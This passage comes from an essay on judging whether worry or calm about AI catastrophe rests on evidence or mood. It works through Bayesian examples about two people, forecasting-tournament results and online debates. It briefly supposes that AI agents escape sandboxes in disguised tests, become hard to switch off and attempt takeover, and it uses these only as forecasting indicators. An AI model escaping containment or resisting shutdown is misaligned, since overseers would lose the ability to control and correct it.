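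For Tom, the unwelcome conclusion is that the danger is serious. He works out that he could live on his savings for eight months while looking for another job, and that he would still take his daughter swimming on Saturdays. He then opens an article that a colleague sent him in the spring, about how hard it would be to switch off AI agents that thousands of businesses depended on. Persuaded by it, he raises his estimate of the chance that a takeover attempt would succeed from 25 to 40 per cent, which brings his overall estimate up to about 5 per cent. The article is a reason for the change, and the exercise only made him willing to read it.

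### Write down what would change your mind

The last check is to name something you might observe by a certain date, the chance that you will observe it, and what your estimate of the risk would be in either case. This makes it harder to explain away evidence against your view, or to claim afterwards that you had expected it.

Your possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the one you hold today, so comparing them with it can reveal contradictions. Carlsmith concludes that you should never think there is more than a 50 per cent chance that your estimate will double, or more than a 10 per cent chance that it will grow tenfold. If your estimate is 1 per cent and you think there is a 20 per cent chance that it will one day be 10 per cent, that possibility alone contributes 2 per cent, so your estimate should already be at least 2 per cent.

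The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99 per cent sure of doom has to think there is less than a 1 per cent chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99 per cent. Carlsmith once overheard a worried person say that they would accept evidence from experience as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort, and he objects that evidence doesn't work that way.

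A person may still have good reason to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign to that effect one mile down the river. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10 per cent. A calm person who expects powerful AI could reasonably foresee a small rise of this kind, but not a jump to 50 per cent.

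Nadia and Tom both choose to watch whether, by the end of 2028, each new generation of agents escapes from sandboxes more often than the last in well-disguised tests. Nadia thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of this. She first writes that it would raise her estimate from 16 to 30 per cent, and that the opposite result would leave it at 16. But those average 23, so either her present estimate is too low or the opposite result should lower it. She settles on 24 per cent if escapes become more common and 8 per cent if they don't, which average 16.

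Tom gives the same observation a 30 per cent chance, and writes that it would frighten him into saying 50. That alone would put him at 15 per cent today, three times his current figure. On reflection he thinks that 50 would be panic, and chooses 15 per cent if escapes become more common and 3 if they don't:

0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 3% = 6.6%

So he raises today's estimate to about 7 per cent, before any agent has been near a sandbox.

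The best evidence for this sort of record-keeping comes from a tournament that Mellers and colleagues ran between 2011 and 2013. Volunteers forecast 199 political events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts until each question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to about 45 minutes of training. One version taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

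The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. A person who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, so lower is better. These are average scores from the first year:

| Forecasters | Forecasts in a question's first week | Forecasts in its last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.31 |
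| Alone, with probability training | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| In a team, no training | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| In a team, with probability training | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Less than an hour of training made a modest difference that lasted for months. By the last week, working in a team had made a bigger difference. But in the first week of the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams.

The tournament also shows why certainty should be checked with a written test. When forecasters said early on that they were 100 per cent sure of an answer, they were right only about 70 per cent of the time. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a failure to update.

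This only partly supports the check. The researchers didn't test whether it helps to write down in advance what would change your mind. Their questions stayed open for about three months on average, and participants saw their scores. Forecasts about 2040 won't be scored for years, but Nadia and Tom can at least score themselves on the sandbox tests.

A written commitment can also hold someone to an estimate they should change. Evidence may arrive that nobody thought to list, or the old estimate may have been careless. Carlsmith warns against keeping a new estimate low just to stay consistent with an old one, and thinks it better to say "oops".

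Nadia can also apply the averaging rule to her diary. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that if your estimates are sound, they should hardly ever swing from 20 to 30 per cent and back ten times. The chance of each rise is at most two thirds and the chance of each fall is at most seven eighths, so the chance of ten full swings is at most about half a per cent. Repeated swings therefore suggest that something other than evidence is moving the estimate. The cause may be mood, but Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may swing because they can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once. Having all the claims on one page should help with that limit.

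### Whether the training lasts

Someone who works through these checks once may not do so again, or may apply them to a fear about AI but forget them when a different fear arises. Research on teaching people to avoid biases is only somewhat encouraging. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced biases by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would make the typical trained student less biased than about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods, and it remains uncertain whether the benefits carry over to decisions outside the classroom.

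Longer training may do better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 397 American undergraduates who took either a semester-long critical thinking class or another philosophy class. The critical thinking class taught simple rules through easy cases, then gave students months of practice at spotting harder ones. Sixteen months later, its students were still much less likely to make four common errors, such as inferring a cause from a correlation. The effects were larger than 0.8 standard deviations, enough to put the typical student ahead of nearly 80 per cent of the comparison group. The class didn't reduce a fifth error, the gambler's fallacy. Students chose their own classes, and none of the five errors was motivated reasoning, so we can't assume that a similar class would help people who strongly want to be alarmed or calm.

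### What Nadia and Tom have learned

The checks on feelings and the checks on reasons can give different answers, so there are four main results:

| What the checks find | If the person was alarmed | If the person was calm |
|---|---|---|
| The feeling has an outside source, and the reasons fail | The alarm was mostly mood, and they can let it go unless new evidence appears | The calm was mostly comfort, and they need to estimate the risk afresh |
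| The feeling has an outside source, but the reasons hold | The fear is partly borrowed, and the concern still stands | The calm is partly borrowed, but the risk still looks small |
| The feeling has no outside source, but the reasons fail | They are responding to AI, but out of proportion | They have made an honest mistake about AI |
| The feeling has no outside source, and the reasons hold | The concern is substantive, as far as they can tell | The calm is justified, as far as they can tell |

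The last row needs its qualification because the person running the checks is the one whose judgement is in doubt, and someone who wants a particular answer strongly enough could bias the results of all five.

Some of Nadia's fear came from her father's illness, and some from evidence she had accepted too easily. Her estimate of the chance that humans permanently lose control to AI by 2040 has fallen from 40 to 16 per cent. That is still a grave risk, and ample reason for her to keep supporting outside tests of new models. But she restarts her pension, because her estimate leaves an 84 per cent chance that no such takeover will happen by then.

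Tom has no emotional outburst to correct, and his estimate changes proportionally far more, from 0.1 to about 7 per cent. He keeps his job for now, but stops telling customers that the danger comes from films. He and Nadia still disagree, mostly about whether very capable systems would try to take control and whether people could stop them.

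## Checks on other people's concerns

Nadia can keep a diary and see her estimate of AI risk fall once her father is well. Her sister, who has listened to her warnings about AI for three years, can judge only by what Nadia says and how she says it. Most people in the sister's position go by how upset the speaker sounds, which is weak evidence.

### Distress and composure

Real dangers frighten people as much as imaginary ones do. Suppose 70 per cent of people with good reasons to expect a catastrophe sound distressed, and so do 75 per cent of people with bad reasons. If the sister thought there was a 50 per cent chance that Nadia's reasons were good, hearing Nadia's distress should lower that estimate only to 48 per cent.

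Distress can also fade while the belief stays. Soareverix, a LessWrong user, read a bleak essay by Yudkowsky and spent nearly a year burned out and crying at night. A few years later, Soareverix agreed with another frightening account of AI but was mostly no longer terrified. A friend who judged the belief by Soareverix's mood would have dismissed it in the first year and respected it later, though it was much the same.

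Calm is just as hard to interpret. In *Sam's Shortform*, Sam described coping half-consciously for several years, mostly by collecting reasons why language models would never lead to superintelligence. When those reasons stopped being reassuring, Sam began having nightmares. Before then, an acquaintance could easily have taken Sam for a level-headed sceptic. Other people accept the danger and show no distress. In a discussion of *Musk's non-missing mood*, one commenter guessed that people are upset when the arguments first convince them, find nothing useful to do, and build up defences. Another replied that AI researchers, at least, could stop their research or switch to safety work. So a calm person may be sincere, but it is fair to ask why they aren't doing what they could.

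Someone's feelings about a risk may concern something different from their reasons for worrying about it. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, a parent explains that the worst thing about AI risk, on reflection, is the possible loss of value for trillions of years, but that the feelings are very often about their small son. Anyone who saw the parent upset about the boy might wrongly conclude that the whole case rested on him.

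Reassurance may be advice rather than a forecast. Readers of *You will be OK* objected that nobody could honestly promise that. The writer agreed that a more accurate title would say that readers will most likely be OK and should mostly act as though they will.

Unworried people may also have a stricter standard of evidence. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought worried people often misread sceptics as accepting the abstract arguments and then behaving carelessly. A laboratory scientist with little patience for philosophy may think such arguments carry no information at all. This looks like complacency from outside, but a strict person should react differently to a good experiment than a careless person would.

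### Comparing what people talk about with what matters

Outsiders can observe what a group spends its time on. The commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* who thought arrival dates got too much attention was proposing a general test, which compares the attention each topic gets with its practical importance and its emotional pull. Topics that are both important and gripping are no use for this test, since everyone would discuss them. The useful topics are those with much more of one quality than the other. The commenter thought arrival dates had more pull than importance, and technical interpretability (research into how models work internally) had more importance than pull.

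To see how the test works, suppose an analyst makes these estimates for a group's newsletter:

| Topic | Share of articles if the group follows practical importance | Share if it follows emotional pull |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival dates | 10% | 40% |
| Interpretability | 30% | 5% |
| Everything else | 60% | 55% |

An article on dates is four times as likely if the group follows emotional pull, and an article on interpretability is six times as likely if it follows importance. If the analyst picks four articles at random and finds three on dates and one on interpretability, the evidence favours emotional pull:

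4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 11

That is strong evidence from four articles, but it depends on the column for practical importance, which the analyst made up. If a second analyst thinks dates deserve 35 per cent of the articles and interpretability 20, the same four articles favour practical importance by nearly 3 to 1. Anyone who decides how important a topic is has already taken a side in the dispute, so the test isn't neutral as intended.

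People in the field disagree about how much dates matter, partly because they have different plans. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, says that most new forecasts make no difference to someone who wants an indefinite pause, and that people like discussing dates because it feels like a game. It also accepts that a good estimate can inform other people's work. Habryka thought it made some sense to concentrate on early dates, because if AI is coming soon, people have to act now. Someone replied that even so, the attention frightening dates attract by themselves is unlikely to be close to the right amount. That is a good reply, but it doesn't establish what the right amount is.

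How much a topic matters also depends on what everyone else is doing. If every funder correctly believes that AI will probably arrive within ten years, and funds only the top-ranked projects, nobody funds work that would take thirty. A group that worked only on such slow projects might look badly out of touch and still be filling the most important gap.

The commenter divided AI safety into an emotional majority and a smaller strategic group, but another division of the field would produce much the same pattern. *aog's Shortform* describes two clusters. The first, around organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI, thinks doom is likely and wants to stop or pause development. The second, around organisations such as Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, works on technical safety alongside the AI companies. Campaigners need to tell the public how soon something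 might happen, while engineers need to know how models work, so an engineer who applied the emphasis test to the campaigners would probably find them emotional even if they were all following a plan.

Groups also choose topics for their audience. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that job losses, cyberattacks and surveillance, which already worry the public, could be a way to get the larger risks into legislation. A campaign that took this advice would talk a lot about jobs, which would be evidence of voters' feelings but hardly any evidence of the campaigners' own.

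The test would be fairer if the group itself rated the importance of each topic. A researcher could ask members to write down their plan and how much each topic matters to it, have strangers rate how gripping the topics are, and only then count the articles. If a group says that dates barely affect its plan but publishes on little else, its members can't attribute the mismatch to the analyst's priorities. The finding would still not show that fear draws them to the topic, since they might simply enjoy guessing dates.

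The same count would work on sceptics. Someone who wants to stay calm will enjoy reading about a chatbot's silly mistake or an old prophecy that failed, but not about agents breaking into another company. If a sceptical newsletter ran ten pieces on silly mistakes for every piece on break-ins, its editors would need to explain the imbalance.

### Measuring mood as people change their minds

Someone in the same thread proposed measuring people's mood by questionnaire or smartwatch, so that nobody has to decide which topics are important. But the same person pointed out that people interested in exercise and psychology may feel better than others anyway, and that people absorbed in AI risk may have less time for either.

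Timing is a problem too. Soareverix would have scored terribly in the first year and much better a few years later without any change of mind, so a study that measured people only once after they became convinced could get either result. It would need to measure them before, soon after and perhaps a year or two later. People who become convinced also often make friends who agree with them. If their mood improves, the friends may be the cause, and the belief may have helped only by leading to those friendships.

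To test the other part of the proposal, that exercise or meditation weakens the belief, a researcher could offer a course to half of a group of volunteers now and to the rest in six months. That would deal with the problem that healthier people choose to exercise. It wouldn't rule out the possibility that people became calmer because they read less news about AI, since someone who goes running four evenings a week has less time for it.

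Researchers should also record beliefs at the time rather than rely on people's memory of them. Valentine told a story in which cold water in one ear had reportedly made some patients give up absurd beliefs for a few minutes, after which they denied ever having done so. Yudkowsky tried it and reported that he hadn't changed his mind about anything notable, and people had to point out that he would have said this whether or not the water had worked.

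### "Every generation expected the end"

Valentine's parents offer a simpler test: looking at how earlier warnings turned out. Palladium's April 2026 essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the ways technology was supposed to destroy civilisation, and says that demand for such apocalypses seems to exceed supply.

The essay's own history doesn't fit the claim about every generation, however. It describes no popular fear of this kind during the Industrial Revolution, or later when trains and electric light changed ordinary life. Some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, and the public took almost no notice. Christian movements had long expected the end of the world, but they expected Christ to cause it and a permanent utopia to follow. The fear that technology would end civilisation became popular only after the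 First World War, when people had seen what industrial weapons could do and reasoned, correctly, that later ones would be worse. The fear would be useless as evidence if people had always been equally afraid, but it started when machines began killing people by the million, so it was at least partly a response to the machines.

Palladium also says that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. Someone who skips that step can still do a rough sum. Valentine complained of a "generator of doom predictions" that had been wrong "the last twenty times". Suppose we treat the warnings as draws from one urn, and start with no idea what share of them come true, so that every share from none to all seems equally likely. A standard formula then gives the chance that the next one comes true:

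(0 successes + 1) ÷ (20 warnings + 2) ≈ 4.5%

A sceptic could reasonably start with a lower expectation and get a lower answer. But the record alone doesn't give an answer close to zero, and a 4.5 per cent chance of losing civilisation would be frightening.

The larger question is which past predictions to count. In a LessWrong argument about whether past doomsayers had been right, one side cited failed predictions of the Rapture. The other cited warnings about lost skills and customs, such as reciting poetry, many of which came true by the standards of the people who gave them. One participant objected that predicting moral decline is different from predicting the apocalypse, even though many people do both, and that examples of moral decline don't show whether AI is more like the Rapture or nuclear war. Another said that picking examples can't settle anything, and that someone would have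 to collect cases without knowing which side they would support.

Such a collection would have to include disasters. Konik, commenting on LessWrong, mentioned the fall of Rome, the collapse of 1177 BC and the end of the Maya civilisation, while noting that people argue over whether these were real collapses. It would also have to include disasters that nobody predicted:

| | Disaster followed | Disaster didn't follow |
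|---|---|---|
| **People had warned of it** | The bombing of cities, which some people foresaw after the First World War | Mass death from the millennium bug; the end of the Mayan calendar |
| **Hardly anyone had warned of it** | Smallpox in the Americas after Columbus | Most years in most places |

People who say that the doomsayers are always wrong are looking only at the top right box. To judge how much a warning is worth, we need to know how much more often disaster follows a warning than follows silence. That comparison requires figures for all four boxes, which nobody in the argument had.

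Some warnings also belong in the top right because people acted on them. Programmers could demonstrate the millennium bug in advance by setting a computer's clock to one second before midnight on 31 December 1999 and seeing what broke, and they could then repair it. A sceptic in the discussion had heard that countries that did little to prepare also had few problems. Others answered that those countries might have had fewer vulnerable computers, or used software that Americans had already fixed. The sceptic could still be right that people made more repairs than the danger required. But we shouldn't credit a warning just because somebody acted on it. After the First World War, fear of another war helped to produce the League of Nations and a treaty limiting warships, but these didn't prevent the Second World War.

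Past warnings of extinction are also hard to learn from, because nobody survives one that comes true. This problem spoiled the safety case for the earlier American collider. Imagine 1,000 planets that each receive five warnings, every one with a real 20 per cent chance of coming true and killing everyone. About 328 planets survive all five, and everybody on them remembers five false alarms. People on another 1,000 planets, where all five warnings were nonsense, remember the same thing. People do survive smaller disasters and keep records of them, so the history of partial collapses and near misses is a better guide than the clean record on extinction.

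Dates that keep slipping are also a weaker sign than they seem. In Valentine's thread, one commenter pointed to a video clip showing that self-driving cars had felt imminent in 2013. Another recalled that the cryptocurrency Ethereum had spent years postponing a change to how it works. In June 2022 that commenter's brother bet that the change would take at least two more years, and it happened that September.

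### Incentives, and who agrees with whom

Incentives give an outsider firmer evidence than tone does, because salaries and shareholdings are easier to check than childhood experiences. It helps to identify exactly which claim an incentive favours. One of Valentine's readers thought that powerful interests would now try to sustain excitement about AI even if research began to fail. Those interests want people to believe that AI will be powerful soon. This is a reason to discount early dates for powerful AI, including those that alarmed people quote, but not to think powerful AI would be safe.

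Testimony is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose an employee of an AI company has a 20 per cent chance of warning the public if a danger is real and a 4 per cent chance if it isn't, while a campaigner's chances are 90 and 60 per cent. A listener who thought the danger was 10 per cent likely should raise that estimate to 36 per cent after the employee's warning, but only to 14 per cent after the campaigner's. If warnings make the company's product sound impressive, however, the employee might give one 10 per cent of the time when there is no danger, and the employee's warning should then raise the estimate only to 18 per cent.

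Status can have the same effect as money. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who want the prestige of building superintelligence and persuade themselves that they must build it first because they would do it most safely. Sincere people who work alongside them conform and become reluctant to support a ban. The writer admits that this is oversimplified and that people lie along a spectrum. An outsider couldn't place a particular engineer on that spectrum, because both types would give the same explanation.

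Worried people also face pressures. In a discussion of *Richard Ngo's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said that some members of that community hesitate to mention a conflict of interest in public for fear of looking like troublemakers. Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote after events that lowered his opinion of Resolution, an alignment organisation, that he would not become less outspoken. But he thought such events made it harder for younger researchers, and those without independent wealth, to follow the truth wherever it led. An outsider can look into what happens to people who dissent. If staff at a charity or company can disagree with its central claim and keep their jobs, their agreement is better evidence for it.

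Agreement is also weaker evidence when people have heard each other's views first. Suppose five people estimate a risk aloud in turn. The first says 30 per cent, which is what they believe. The others each privately think 10 per cent, but report the midpoint between that and the average of the estimates they have heard. They say 20, 17.5, about 16 and about 15. The five public estimates average about 20 per cent, compared with 14 for the private ones, and the group looks more united than it is. If the first speaker had been a confident sceptic, the same deference would have lowered the others' estimates.

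The remedy is for people to say what they think before they defer to others. One forecaster in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* does roughly this to avoid starting a cascade, and says that taking other people's views into account makes the forecast wider and its middle date later. The forecaster adds that it is hard to separate a private view from other people's views, since the private view also came from talking to people.

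Asking people one at a time can reveal disagreement that a group's public statements hide. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people in AI safety about views that often exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but the interviewer found more opposition to such standard views than expected, and the field seemed more divided than an outsider might infer. The sample is small, but it gives outsiders reason not to assume that "the AI safety community" shares one view or one set of motives.

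### Describing a view so that its holder accepts it

Before explaining why someone believes something, a critic can try to state the belief so that the person says, "Yes, that's what I think." This helps the critic avoid explaining a belief that nobody holds. Valentine's critics sometimes got the argument wrong. One summarised it as saying that all the doom was correct but wouldn't arrive soon, and diagnosed normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will carry on as usual. Valentine replied, "Uh, no," having actually suggested that people should ask what was exaggerating the alarm if it turned out to be exaggerated again.

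Another reader did much better, despite doubting that the trauma story fitted the facts. In this reader's version, ideas about astronomically good or bad futures spread easily, and people then take serious action because the ideas have come to seem more probable than they are. Valentine disagreed with some details but felt understood, and called this version "exactly the kind of thing" to hope for.

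This version left out the trauma, which was the part readers found hardest to believe. A critic who improves an opponent's argument in this way may end up discussing a better view that the opponent doesn't hold. The critic can guard against this by asking the opponent whether the new version still represents their view. Here the omission was fair, because Valentine had said all along that the trauma was only an example.

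Each side in the AI dispute has a favourite description of the other that would fail the test. If a sceptic says that worried people are terrified, several of them will reply that they feel fine. The laboratory scientist, who has thought about the risk and wants data, would object to a worried person's claim that sceptics haven't thought about it. A critic who passes the test by describing a view accurately can still be wrong about why people hold it.

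### Raising the question without insulting anyone

Valentine tried twice to tell LessWrong readers that their fear might not be about AI, and they responded differently to the two posts. The earlier post compared preoccupation with AI to alcoholism and told people who felt stressed about AI that they were hallucinating. Some readers were grateful for it, while others called it manipulative. One critic said it would have been very valuable if it had claimed only that some people's alarm comes from an old pain, explained why, and offered ways for readers to find out whether theirs does. Another wanted a list of perhaps a dozen signs, so that readers could check which applied to them and someone could count the responses. A third largely agreed with the advice but stopped reading because the post made them feel awful and helpless.

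The 2025 post admitted that the theory might be wrong, supported the work people were already doing, and proposed a date to revisit the issue. One reader called it a significantly improved version that had taken the earlier criticism to heart. Another thought that telling a group its trauma prevents it from judging its own arguments came close to gaslighting. The comparison is loose, because the posts differed in much more than tone and different people may have commented on them.

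One reader, who found the second post less annoying than the first, drew a more precise comparison. The reader found Valentine's reply in the comments to the person who expected a single breakthrough and wouldn't name it less annoying still. A critic might say that you seem to be wrapped up in a trauma narrative, so they won't bother with your arguments, and you have basically no way to show that this is false. Or a critic might say that your reasons may be good, but that they can't tell whether you are right or have fallen for an idea that spreads because it is frightening.

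The reader could only say that the second claim was "subtly different somehow". One difference is that it describes what the critic can see, which the critic is in a position to know. It also lets the other person respond with the reason, a date, or an observation that would separate the two cases. But it can become an excuse. A critic who says "I can't tell whether you're right" about an argument that has been in print for years, and hasn't read it, should read it.

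Even careful wording can be taken as an insult. Valentine began one reply with "I think your logic slipped", meaning it as a friendly warning, like telling a climber about a bad foothold. The other person heard "you are stupid". Another participant thought Valentine should have talked to many people directly before describing them all in public, because once people are defending themselves, it is hard to find out what they really disagree about.

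A LessWrong commenter who had spent years studying cognitive biases saw no perfect way to deal with motivated reasoning in a disagreement. Accusing people of it sounds hostile and can split the discussion into two camps, but saying nothing leaves out something the commenter believed was everywhere. The commenter suggested always mentioning the motives on one's own side too. People worried about AI are loyal to their group and want to be proved right. Many of them also love technology, hope that AI will save their families from disease and death, and would be delighted to find an argument that let them say "let's build it".

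Nadia's sister could start by admitting that she would like the danger to be small, partly because she is tired of hearing about it. Then she could say that she can't tell whether 40 per cent is right, and ask what Nadia would expect to see by next Christmas if the figure were 4 per cent.
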